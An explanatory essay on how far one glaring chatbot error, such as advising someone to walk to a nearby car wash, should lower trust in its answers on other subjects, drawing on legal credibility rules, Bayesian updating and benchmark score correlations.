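# Should one glaring AI blunder lower trust in its answers on unrelated subjects?

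## The question and two opposite rules of thumb

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer questions on almost any subject, including many hard ones. They also make mistakes that a child would not make. Such a mistake is evidence about the model, but it is not obvious how much it bears on the model's answers about other subjects. The problem is older than AI. Courts have long had to decide how to treat the rest of a witness's testimony after catching one falsehood, and newspaper readers face a similar problem when they find a bad article on a subject they know.

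One well-documented mistake concerns a car wash. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is to drive. In 20 trials with no added instructions, the model never gave that answer. The question had become a popular challenge online, and IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one chatbot's reasoning that the owner would "spend longer starting the car, pulling out and finding a spot" than walking.

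Most other models did no better. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six phrasings of the question, comparing the probabilities each model assigned to "walk" and "drive". Six of the seven favored walking on every phrasing. Those six also did badly on two similar errands, filling the tank at a nearby gas station and replacing a flat tire at a nearby tire shop. Across all three errands, they got 9 of 108 prompts right.

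Suppose the person who got the car-wash answer then asks whether a landlord can keep their deposit. The chatbot replies at once, in clear paragraphs. The user can ignore the reply, believe it as readily as before the car-wash answer, or believe it somewhat less. The reply is harder to check than the car-wash advice, which is why the user asked.

AI models still made elementary mistakes in late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published that November, presents a test made up entirely of easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. At 98%, a user who asks fifty such questions should expect about one mistake.

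### One model, many subjects

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Its developer then trains it further to give answers that people find useful. What it learns is stored in one large set of numbers, its weights, and the same weights produce the answers about the lease and the car wash. The text covered both subjects, so neither needed a separate program. A person who needs a lawyer and a doctor visits two offices, and does not think worse of the doctor when the lawyer makes a mistake. A chatbot gives both kinds of advice in one window and in the same assured tone. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that using a chatbot encourages people to assume that polished answers are correct.

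Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to score many models in the same way. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately difficult benchmark with 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. Kelly and colleagues' test takes its name from that exam but covers the easy end of the difficulty scale.

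A *glaring blunder* is an error that an ordinary person would spot at once and not expect from a competent source. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions by nearly the same standard. Each had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or plain perception, and have what they call shock value, meaning that failing it looks absurd for such a strong model. Because the definition depends only on how an error looks to people, two blunders that look equally foolish can have quite different causes.

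A *subject* is a set of questions that people group together, such as arithmetic, medicine or grammar. Research papers often call it a "domain". People chose these groupings for their own purposes, and a model's abilities need not follow them.

*Reliability* is the share of questions in a subject that a system answers correctly. If a model gets 90 of 100 typical questions about leases right, its reliability on leases is 90%. Kelly and colleagues use the word more strictly, to mean answering correctly and consistently over repeated attempts and close variants of a question. By that measure, the five best models they tested averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest score, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

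*Trust* is the belief that a system will perform well, and *reliance* is acting on its output. A person can have one without the other. Axios describes research from March 2026 which found that service workers fail to check AI-generated content mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. Such a worker may rely on the tool without having much faith in it. A patient may think a chatbot is probably right about a symptom and still call a doctor.

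### False in one thing, false in everything

The most sweeping response to a blunder is the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, "false in one thing, false in everything", which holds that a witness caught in one falsehood should be disbelieved on the rest. Associate Judge Harris, of the District of Columbia's highest court, traced its history in *Kinard v. United States* (1980). Under the old common law, a felony conviction disqualified a person from testifying. Perjury was a felony, so jurors who found that a witness had committed perjury at the trial had to disregard all of that witness's testimony. American courts inherited the rule as a jury instruction, but few applied it in this mandatory form, and by 1980 only Georgia still did. Several other jurisdictions kept a milder version, which lets jurors disregard the testimony but doesn't require it.

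The facts of *Kinard* show why judges had lost patience even with the mild version. A jury had convicted a man of trying to steal bed linen from a department store. Two store officers contradicted each other about whether they had discussed the case before the trial, so the defense asked for the *falsus in uno* instruction, and the trial judge refused. Whether the officers had talked had little to do with whether the man had walked past the cash registers with four sheets in his bag. The appeals court upheld the refusal and abandoned the instruction for future cases. Harris reasoned that jurors already know they may disbelieve a witness, and that a special instruction may suggest the judge thinks someone has lied. Harris also quoted the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who thought the maxim in its stronger forms was "absolutely false as a maxim of life".

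Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses*, a model instruction for federal trials in the western states, jurors who decide that a witness deliberately testified untruthfully about something important may disbelieve everything that witness said, or accept the parts they think are true. The instruction addresses honest error separately, noting that people forget things and that jurors should not reject testimony merely because it differs from other testimony. California's criminal instruction, CALCRIM No. 226, is slightly stronger, saying that jurors "should consider" disbelieving everything a deliberate liar says. New Jersey judges can decide whether to give such an instruction, but a note in New Jersey Courts' *False in One* (1998) bars them from using the words "false in one, false in all" when they give it.

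All these instructions reserve total disbelief for deliberate lies. This makes sense because a witness who lies under oath has shown a willingness to deceive that could affect every other answer. Jurors already know that memory is fallible, so they learn little about the rest of the testimony when a witness misremembers the color of a car.

Some errors are hard to classify as lies or honest mistakes. Justice Joseph Story of the U.S. Supreme Court observed in 1822 that when a witness misstates something he could hardly be mistaken about, such as the country where he was born, it is very difficult to believe that he did so innocently. The same inference does not apply to chatbots, because language models accidentally make glaring errors that a competent person would not. The absurdity of the car-wash answer is therefore no evidence of deceit, though some other failures do look more like lying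 than incompetence.

### An expert and two articles that did not exist

In January 2025 a federal district judge in Minnesota applied the maxim's logic, without citing it, to a person who had trusted a chatbot. The case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, challenged a state law against spreading deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) to influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who studies misinformation. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated the false citations while Hancock was using it to draft the text, and he had not checked them.

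Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not dispute Hancock's expertise. Hancock stood by the substance of the declaration, and Provinzino acknowledged that it might be accurate. She excluded the entire declaration anyway and declined to consider a corrected version, writing that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court".

This goes further than the jury instructions, since nobody had lied. But Provinzino was considering more than how much of the declaration was true. Hancock had signed it under penalty of perjury. Fake citations waste the time of the court and the other side, and lawyers who file them already face serious consequences, so she saw no reason to treat an expert more leniently. A reader who only wants to know whether Hancock is right about deepfakes doesn't have these concerns and could check the remaining citations and keep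 whatever is accurate.

The distrust also had limits. Provinzino admitted the state's second declaration, by Jevin West of the University of Washington, which covered much the same topics. Hancock explained that he normally checks citations with reference software when he writes academic articles, but had not done so this time. Provinzino found this troubling because a sworn document calls for more care than an article. Still, the explanation is fairly reassuring about Hancock's other work. Skipping the check could have let an error into any paragraph of the declaration, but it gives little reason to doubt the papers in which he did check.

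In 2026, another federal court, in Washington State, used almost the same words when it excluded an expert's report over citations that AI tools had invented. According to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026), the court found the citations made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable under the federal rule on expert testimony.

### Turning the page

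The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) complained of the opposite habit in a speech. A newspaper reader finds an article on a familiar subject full of errors, sometimes with cause and effect reversed, then takes the foreign news seriously, as if the paper were more accurate there. "You turn the page, and forget what you know," Crichton said. He called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it. Others have since applied the label to chatbots, including Nielsen in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*.

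Crichton contrasted the effect with *falsus in uno*. He argued that in court and in ordinary life, people soon discount everything a known liar tells them, and that they forget to do this only with the media. He thought the rest of the newspaper was almost certainly not worth reading. He had no data. His speech attacked speculation in the press, and he said at the start that he would speculate too, making bald assertions without factual support. The reader he described had also found several errors that took expert knowledge to see, whereas a glaring blunder may be a single error that anyone can see.

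The reporter who got the physics wrong probably did not write the foreign news, so a reader who remembers the error may still have good reason to judge the two pages separately.

### A shared cause

Both the maxim and Crichton's complaint assume, without saying so, that whatever caused the first error also affects the next answer. With a perjurer, the shared cause is the willingness to lie. With a newspaper, it might be an editor who sends reporters to cover things they do not understand, and with Hancock's declaration, it was the skipped check. Where there is no shared cause, the advice to distrust everything has no basis and the habit of turning the page is sensible.

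The car-wash answer does seem to have an identifiable cause. *The Model Says Walk* reports that every model shifted toward driving when the distance in the question was hidden, neutralized or contradicted. Changing the errand had smaller effects, in no consistent direction. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested for the same weakness more widely. They gave 12 models 1,145 questions that invite a calculation but rest on an impossible premise, such as lighting a lighter 50 meters under water. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, but the researchers had selected questions that made models fail, so this figure doesn't show how models do in everyday use. When they removed the framing of the task, models that had gone along with a trap could often produce the common-sense fact that should have stopped them. Consistent with this, Jo found that a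 prompt that made the model state the goal before answering raised its score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%.

So the models often had the relevant knowledge, but a conspicuous number in the question kept them from using it. The same problem could occur well beyond errands, but which questions it affected would not depend on their subject. It might spoil an answer about the lease if the question were full of dates and sums and left out the point that mattered. A plain question about the notice period would be less likely to trigger it.

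How far a blunder should lower trust therefore depends on how often models' failures have causes that extend to other subjects, which researchers can study by comparing scores. Finding out how far a blunder actually lowers trust requires experiments on people. Users may give up a good source of legal information because it blundered on a question about a car wash, or they may forget the blunder and keep trusting the model, like Crichton's newspaper reader. Neither Crichton nor the judges measured which is more common.

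## How much one error should lower expectations elsewhere

Users can rarely be sure whether the cause of a blunder also affects answers on other subjects, but they can still use probability theory to calculate how far to lower their expectations. The calculation depends on what they believed about the system before the error, how firmly they believed it, and their estimate of how closely its reliability in one subject tracks its reliability in another.

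### The formula

Let A be the subject of the error and B the other subject. The user does not know the system's true reliability in either, but expects it to be mA in A and mB in B. The standard deviations sA and sB measure the user's uncertainty about these figures, and are roughly the typical distance between the expected reliability and the true one. The correlation between the system's reliability in A and in B is r. If r is 1, a system that is worse than expected in A is always correspondingly worse in B, while if r is 0, its reliability in A is no guide to its reliability in B.

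Suppose a user has one of a very large number of systems that all look the same but differ in their reliability in A and in B. The user doesn't know which one they have. If every system were asked one question in A, systems that are weak in A would make up a larger share of those that answered wrongly than of the whole, because they err more often. The user's system has just made an error in A, so it belongs to the group that answered wrongly, and the user should now expect its reliability in B to be that group's average.

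Working out that average takes only a few steps. The share of all systems that err in A is 1 − mA. A particular system errs in A and then answers a question in B correctly with probability (1 − a) × b, which equals b − ab. Across all the systems, the average of b is mB. The average of ab is mA × mB + r × sA × sB, which follows from the definition of correlation. Subtracting the second average from the first gives mB × (1 − mA) − r × sA × sB. Dividing by the share that err gives the result:

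**Expected reliability in B after one error in A = mB − (r × sA × sB) / (1 − mA)**

Multiplying 1 − a by b assumes that the answers are independent once the two reliabilities are fixed. If the user knew that a system was right 90% of the time in both subjects, seeing it get one question wrong would not change the odds on the next. The assumption can fail within a single conversation, since a chatbot's later answers depend on the earlier text, including any mistakes. It also fails when someone asks the same question repeatedly, so the 20 failures in Jo's car-wash trials should count as much closer to one error than to twenty.

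If r is 0, the fraction is 0 and the error has no effect on B. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, treated this as the rational standard. Their participants used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures, and the researchers expected a rational user to start afresh with each task because the system's accuracy could differ between them. But accuracy can differ between tasks and still be correlated. A user may expect 30% accuracy in grammar and 90% on pictures, and still think that a system that does worse than expected in grammar will probably do worse than expected on pictures. Starting afresh is right only if performance on one task is uninformative about the other, or if the user was already certain of the system's accuracy on one of them.

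### A worked example

Suppose a user expects the chatbot to be right 90% of the time about errands and 90% of the time about leases, and holds each belief as firmly as if they had watched it answer 20 questions in that subject and get 18 right. Statisticians write such a belief as Beta(18, 2), a distribution that spreads probability over every possible reliability from 0% to 100%. The first number works like a count of right answers and the second like a count of wrong ones, so the mean is 18/20, or 90%. The standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and the distribution gives a 90% chance that the true reliability is between about 77% and 98%.

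The chatbot now gets an errand question wrong. This adds one to the count of wrong answers in that subject, so the belief about its accuracy there becomes Beta(18, 3), with a mean of 18/21, or 85.7%.

For leases, with a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives a drop of 0.7 × 0.0655 × 0.0655 / 0.1 = 0.03, so expected reliability falls from 90% to 87%. About six correct answers on leases would bring it back to 90%, as long as the user can tell that they are correct. It takes nine correct answers about errands to restore the estimate for errands.

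With a correlation of 0.2, expected reliability on leases falls only to 89.1%, and about two correct answers make up the loss.

How firmly someone held the original belief matters as much as the correlation. Someone trying a new chatbot for the first time may also expect 90%, but only as firmly as if they had seen five answers. Someone with a long record of checked answers may hold that belief as firmly as if they had seen 200. The table shows what each should expect after one error, assuming the belief started at 90% and was equally firm in both subjects.

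| Correlation between subjects | Belief worth 5 observations | Belief worth 20 | Belief worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as an error in B itself) | 75.0% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| 0.7 | 79.5% | 87.0% | 89.7% |
| 0.2 | 87.0% | 89.1% | 89.9% |

A new user who thinks the subjects are only weakly related (a correlation of 0.2) should end up at 87%, and so should a more experienced user who thinks the correlation is 0.7. Two people who see the same blunder and agree about how the subjects are related can therefore reasonably react very differently. When the beliefs about the two subjects are equally firm, the drop is r × m / (n + 1), where r is the correlation, m is the reliability expected before the blunder, and n is the number of observations each belief is worth.

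Few people know their own n, but it can be worked out from their predictions. Biswas and colleagues asked each participant how likely the AI was to get the next question right, and what they would think if it got that question right or wrong. The researchers used the answers to work out how firm the starting belief was. A user who says 90%, but would say 75% after one error, has a starting belief worth about five observations.

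The effect also depends on how uncertain the user is about the chatbot's reliability in each subject. Suppose the belief about errands is still worth 20 observations, but the user is a letting agent who checks the chatbot's answers on leases every day, so the belief about leases is worth 200. Even with a correlation of 0.7, an error about errands would then lower expected reliability on leases by only about one point, because the chatbot already has a long, good record there.

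Most chatbots cover far more than two subjects, and each pair of subjects has its own correlation. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) presents models of people's trust across many tasks. One uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method in which an observation about one task shifts the estimate for another according to how similar the two are. The tasks are represented by numbers derived from their English descriptions, and the model learns which ones people treat as similar. This is useful for predicting how far people's trust will spread. To decide how far it *should* spread, a user needs to know which of the system's abilities are correlated, and test scores from many AI models can help show this.

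### Why an error counts for more than a success

By the same reasoning, a correct answer in A raises expected reliability in B by r × sA × sB / mA. This differs from the formula for an error only in its sign and its denominator, which is now the chance of a correct answer instead of the chance of an error.

At 90% reliability, the fraction's denominator is 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for an error, so an error should move the user's expectation nine times as far as a correct answer does. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.7, an error lowers expected reliability on leases by 3 points, while a correct answer raises it by a third of a point. Correct answers are nine times as common, so the two effects balance on average. They have to balance, because a user who could predict which way their expectation would move should already have changed it.

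How much an error should count relative to a success depends on how accurate the user thinks the system is. If the user expects 98% of answers to be right, an error should count 49 times as much as a success. At 50% they count equally, and below that a success counts for more because it is more surprising. As chatbots improve, a sensible user should react more strongly to each error relative to each success.

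So people who remember one mistake and barely notice nine correct answers are not necessarily being unfair. To show that they overreact, a researcher has to compare their loss of trust with the loss the calculation supports, not just show that errors affect trust more than successes do.

### All-or-nothing sources

The legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") has a close counterpart in the mathematics of unreliable sources. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann modeled a scientific instrument whose quality the user does not know. They assumed that it is either fully reliable, and so never wrong, or a "randomizer" whose readings have no connection to the truth. They described this as an idealization.

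In this model, one known error shows that the instrument is a randomizer, because a fully reliable instrument cannot make an error. Its other readings therefore carry no information. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) give the example of a source that answers yes, then no, then yes to the same question. The contradiction alone reduces the probability that the source is reliable to zero, however much the user trusted it beforehand, so the user should return to what they believed before hearing from it.

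The conclusion is so severe because the model cannot represent a source that is right 90% of the time. *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson, 2014) describes a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson that can. In it, the user assigns a probability to every possible degree of reliability, from always wrong to always right, and after an error shifts some probability from the higher degrees to the lower ones. The Beta distribution in the worked example represents this kind of belief. Chatbots plainly fall between perfect and random, so Olsson's model suits them better, and it does not support the maxim.

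### When the user is not sure it was an error

The calculation so far assumes that the user knows the answer was wrong. Users nearly always notice a glaring blunder, but they are much less likely to notice a wrong answer about a lease.

Merdes and colleagues distinguish two ways of judging a source. The first compares its past reports with what turned out to be true, as when the maker of a pregnancy test finds out who was pregnant. The second compares its reports with what the user already believes. If a chatbot's answer sounds wrong, the user trusts the chatbot a little less and becomes a little less sure of their own opinion.

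Suppose the user is 80% sure that a landlord may not keep a deposit for ordinary wear, and the chatbot answers that the landlord may. The user's belief about the chatbot is again Beta(18, 2), and the question has only two possible answers. Under Olsson's model, the user should now give the chatbot a 69% chance of being right. Expected reliability falls only from 90% to 89%, compared with 85.7% after a known error. If the user had been 99% sure, expected reliability would fall to 86.1%.

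*A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson, 2011) shows the same pattern in a computer simulation of Sherlock Holmes characters. In one run, Inspector Lestrade thinks a claim is 93% likely to be true. His own investigation then points the other way, and his trust in his investigations falls from 0.50 to 0.36. Mrs Hudson thinks the claim is 41% likely when Holmes asserts it. Her trust in Holmes falls from 0.634 to 0.628, and she now thinks the claim is more likely true than false.

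Judging a source by one's own opinions does not help much. Merdes and colleagues simulated users who received ten reports from a source and adjusted their trust after each one. The users' final beliefs were barely more accurate than those of a user who started with the same moderate trust and never changed it. When the source was wrong more often than right, none of them detected it, because a source that consistently repeats a falsehood looks the same as one that consistently repeats a truth. Giving the users accurate background knowledge about how often such claims are true helped only in some cases.

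A blunder is unusually good evidence in one respect, since the user can be confident it is wrong. But it may be evidence about a different subject from the one the user is asking about. Bovens and Hartmann describe how to get clear evidence about the right subject through what scientists call calibration. An archaeologist who doubts a dating technique can try it on artifacts that have their dates carved into them. The test cases should be "roughly of the same nature" as the artifact in question, and varied enough not to all repeat the same test.

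A tenant can do much the same by asking the chatbot a few legal questions whose answers they already know. Its accuracy on those questions is probably a much better guide to its accuracy about the deposit than its mistake about the car wash is. The results from a handful of such questions could easily outweigh the original blunder, whether they raise or lower the tenant's trust.

### How much "glaring" adds

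The formula gives every error in a subject the same weight, but some errors are much stronger signs of a serious fault than others. Whether an absurd error deserves extra weight, as a user may feel it does, depends on which systems make such errors.

*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) uses the likelihood ratio to measure how informative a piece of evidence is. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless. Here the evidence is the blunder, and the hypothesis is that the system has a fault that affects many subjects.

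Suppose the user starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the chatbot is faulty in this way. A sound chatbot would answer 95% of lease questions correctly, and a faulty one 70%. Before any blunder, the user should expect about 94% of its lease answers to be correct (0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70%).

Now the chatbot makes a blunder that is 20 times as likely from a faulty system as from a sound one. The odds that it is faulty were 1 to 19. Multiplying by 20 makes them 20 to 19, so the probability of a fault is now 51%. Expected accuracy on leases falls to about 82%. If the blunder is only twice as likely from a faulty system, the odds become 2 to 19, the probability of a fault is just under 10%, and expected accuracy falls to about 93%.

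A faulty system gives an ordinary wrong answer about a lease 30% of the time, and a sound system does so 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, and expected accuracy falls to 89%. The blunder with a ratio of 2 is weaker evidence than this ordinary mistake, however ridiculous it looks. The car-wash answer may be such a blunder. Almost every model tested in *The Model Says Walk* gave it, so it does little to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

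An adult who said to walk to the car wash would be joking, confused or ill, but the likelihood ratio for a chatbot has to be based on how chatbots fail. A reply of unrelated words might deserve a high ratio if reliable chatbots almost never produce such replies.

The drop also depends on how likely the user thought a fault was before the blunder. If they had put the chance at only 1%, the blunder with a ratio of 20 would lower expected accuracy from about 95% to 91%. No blunder can lower expected accuracy below 70% in this example, because even a system that is certainly faulty gets 70% of lease questions right. Proof of a fault would therefore not justify throwing out every answer, though it might well be a reason to check them all.

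### Blunders that other people found

Many users hear about a blunder through a screenshot on social media. This can be much weaker evidence than running into the same error themselves, because of how the screenshot reached them.

Suppose a sound chatbot makes a certain kind of blunder once in 100,000 answers, and a faulty one makes it once in 5,000. If a user asks one question and gets such a blunder, that result was 20 times as likely from the faulty chatbot. But at a billion answers a day, the sound chatbot would make about 10,000 of these blunders daily and the faulty one about 200,000. Either way, someone is almost certain to post a screenshot of one. The likelihood ratio for the existence of such a screenshot is therefore very close to 1, and a user who sees it should still expect about 94% accuracy on leases.

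The ratio shrinks as the pool of answers grows. If a friend asks 100 questions and reports the worst reply, a blunder in it still has a ratio of almost 20. If the friend reports the worst of 100,000 replies collected by an office, the ratio is only about 1.6, because a sound system has a 63% chance of blundering at least once and a faulty one is nearly certain to. To interpret a blunder, the user needs to know roughly how many answers somebody searched to find it.

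The person who posted the screenshot may also be unreliable. Hahn and colleagues show that the strength of a message and the reliability of its source combine multiplicatively, so even overwhelming evidence from a doubtful source has a limited effect on belief. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a poster reports honestly, and that a dishonest one would post a picture of a blunder half the time, whether or not the system was faulty. The likelihood ratio for the picture is then at most 4, which it reaches if a faulty system would always make the blunder and a sound one never would. With a ratio of 4, expected accuracy on leases would fall to 91%.

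A screenshot of a chatbot's mistake is still useful to someone who wants to ask the same question. An error rate is far better for judging the whole system because it takes into account successes as well as failures. Kelly and colleagues' scores on easy questions are therefore much more informative than any number of widely shared mistakes. The number of screenshots is a poor substitute for an error rate because it also depends on how many people use the chatbot and how funny they find its mistakes.

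### When a lower expectation should change a decision

A fall in expected reliability matters in practice only if it leads the user to do something different. Let G be what the user gains by acting on a correct answer and L what they lose by acting on a wrong one, both compared with not using the answer at all. If p is the probability that the answer is right, acting on it pays on average when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L. Rearranged, this gives a threshold:

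**Rely on the answer if p is greater than L / (L + G)**

The threshold is 50% when the possible loss equals the possible gain, 75% when the loss is three times the gain, and 90% when it is nine times the gain.

In the worked example, the errand error lowered expected reliability on leases from 90% to 87%. That changes the decision only if the threshold lies between those two figures, which means the loss is between about 6.7 and 9 times the gain. The blunder makes no difference to a user choosing a recipe, because a bad answer would do little harm. It also makes no difference to a user who faces a loss 50 times the gain, because that user should not have been relying on the chatbot even at 90%. The stronger blunder, which lowered expected accuracy from 94% to 82%, changes more decisions, namely those where the loss is between about 4.6 and 15 times the gain.

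The alternative to the chatbot's answer is often the user's own. Biswas and colleagues describe a long-standing view of automation in which people rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. This is also the sensible rule if right and wrong answers have the same consequences whoever gives them. A user who would guess correctly about a lease 60% of the time should prefer the chatbot's answer whether they expect it to be right 90% or 87% of the time.

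Small drops in expected reliability matter more when the user can check the answer. Suppose acting on a wrong answer about the deposit would cost $1,000, and calling a tenants' adviser, who will certainly know, would take $120 worth of time. At 90% reliability, the expected cost of an error is $100, so the user should skip the call. A drop to 87% raises the expected number of errors by 30% and their expected cost to $130, so the user should call.

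## What correlations between benchmark scores show

The correlations of 0.7 and 0.2 in the worked examples were only illustrations. Benchmark results give a better idea of the real correlation, because researchers have run hundreds of language models on the same tests in math, science, coding and other subjects.

### From scores to correlations

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Here is a small made-up one.

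| Model | Law | Medicine | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 85% |
| D | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| E | 90% | 85% | 85% |

The correlation between law and medicine is calculated by first subtracting each column's average, which is 70% in every case, from the scores in that column. Model A is 20 points below average in law and 15 below in medicine, and multiplying these differences gives 300. The products for all five models add up to 800. The squared differences add up to 1,000 for law and 800 for medicine. Dividing the sum of the products by the square root of 1,000 × 800 gives a correlation of 0.89. The same steps give 0.72 for law and arithmetic, and 0.37 for medicine and arithmetic.

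This is the ordinary, or Pearson, correlation. Many AI studies instead use Spearman's rank correlation, which applies the same calculation to the models' ranks on each test. It ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which helps when some tests are much harder than others.

Error rates have the same correlations as scores. A score of 80% is an error rate of 20%, so a model that is 10 points above average in score is 10 points below average in errors. Calculating the correlation between two benchmarks involves multiplying each model's difference from the average on one by its difference on the other. Switching to error rates changes the sign of both differences, so their product stays the same. The correlation uses only each model's total score on each benchmark, so it doesn't show whether different models get the same questions wrong.

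Dozens of benchmarks form hundreds of pairs, so researchers often summarize the correlations with principal component analysis. They rescale the columns so that all vary equally, then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of columns that captures the most variation between models. In the made-up table, it gives all three subjects positive weight and accounts for 78% of the variation, compared with a third if the subjects were uncorrelated. A single dimension that dominates like this is called a *general factor*. Factor analysis, a related method, summarizes only the variation that tests share.

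The first component's share of the variance depends on both the correlations between tests and the number of tests. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K. A correlation of 0.7 gives a share of 76% with five tests and 71.5% with twenty. Shares are therefore somewhat higher in studies that use only a few tests, even when the correlation is the same.

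### Ability and difficulty

Models often take different tests, which makes their average scores hard to compare. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, deals with this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks. Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which controls how quickly scores rise with ability:

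**Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units above it 98%. The same two models should score 50% and 88% on a benchmark one unit harder, so the same difference in ability produces a gap of 10 points on the easier benchmark and 38 on the harder one.

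Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores came closest to the actual ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models on one scale even when they have taken different tests.

The equation gives each model only one ability, so it implies that a better model should do better on every test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and say they chose it for simplicity. The equation still predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation between models. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted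 on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

### The measured correlations

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. The pattern is usually even stronger in language models.

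*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews three early studies. Burnell and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They described the results with three factors, labeled language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. Ruan and colleagues (2024) analyzed 77 models on seven benchmarks, and their first component accounted for about 80% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models and a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation.

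Epoch AI later found the same typical figure on newer benchmarks, a median rank correlation of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks into math, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The full write-up gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and swaps the two category figures in its notes on method. Epoch AI's shorter summary, *benchmark scores are well correlated*, confirms the count of 15 and that the higher figure is for pairs in the same category.

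Whether two tests cover the same subject matters less than a user might expect. In Epoch AI's figures, a poor score on one math test predicts a poor score on a coding test almost as well as it predicts a poor score on another math test.

Two other studies found similarly strong correlations. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used July 2026 results for 96 model configurations (particular models at particular reasoning settings) on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the twelve imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools, and these correlated almost as strongly with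 the academic tests as with one another. Both studies took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent evidence.

Averages like these hide large differences between pairs of tasks. Kearns examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of reasoning puzzle and found an average rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that involve recalling details from a list, one about penguins and one about colored objects, but only 0.11 between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying. A user who applied the average to that last pair would infer far too much from an error on one task.

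The weakest general factor comes from *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 54 open models text versions of 13 tasks that psychologists use with people. One task is to say whether a letter matches the one two steps earlier, and another is to name a color while ignoring a word that names a different color. The first component accounted for only 39% of the variation, which implies an average correlation of 0.34 at most. Some of these tasks resemble things people expect any competent source to manage, so this result may be more relevant to glaring blunders than a correlation between two advanced exams. But all the models were open, many were small, and some tasks changed considerably when the researchers turned them into text.

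Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models tests adapted from psychology. The models' combined scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on eleven standard benchmarks. But one component, visual puzzles in which the model picks the missing piece of a pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09 with those averages. Ten models are too few to estimate this figure precisely, but a model that does well on standard benchmarks clearly won't necessarily do well on every kind of puzzle.

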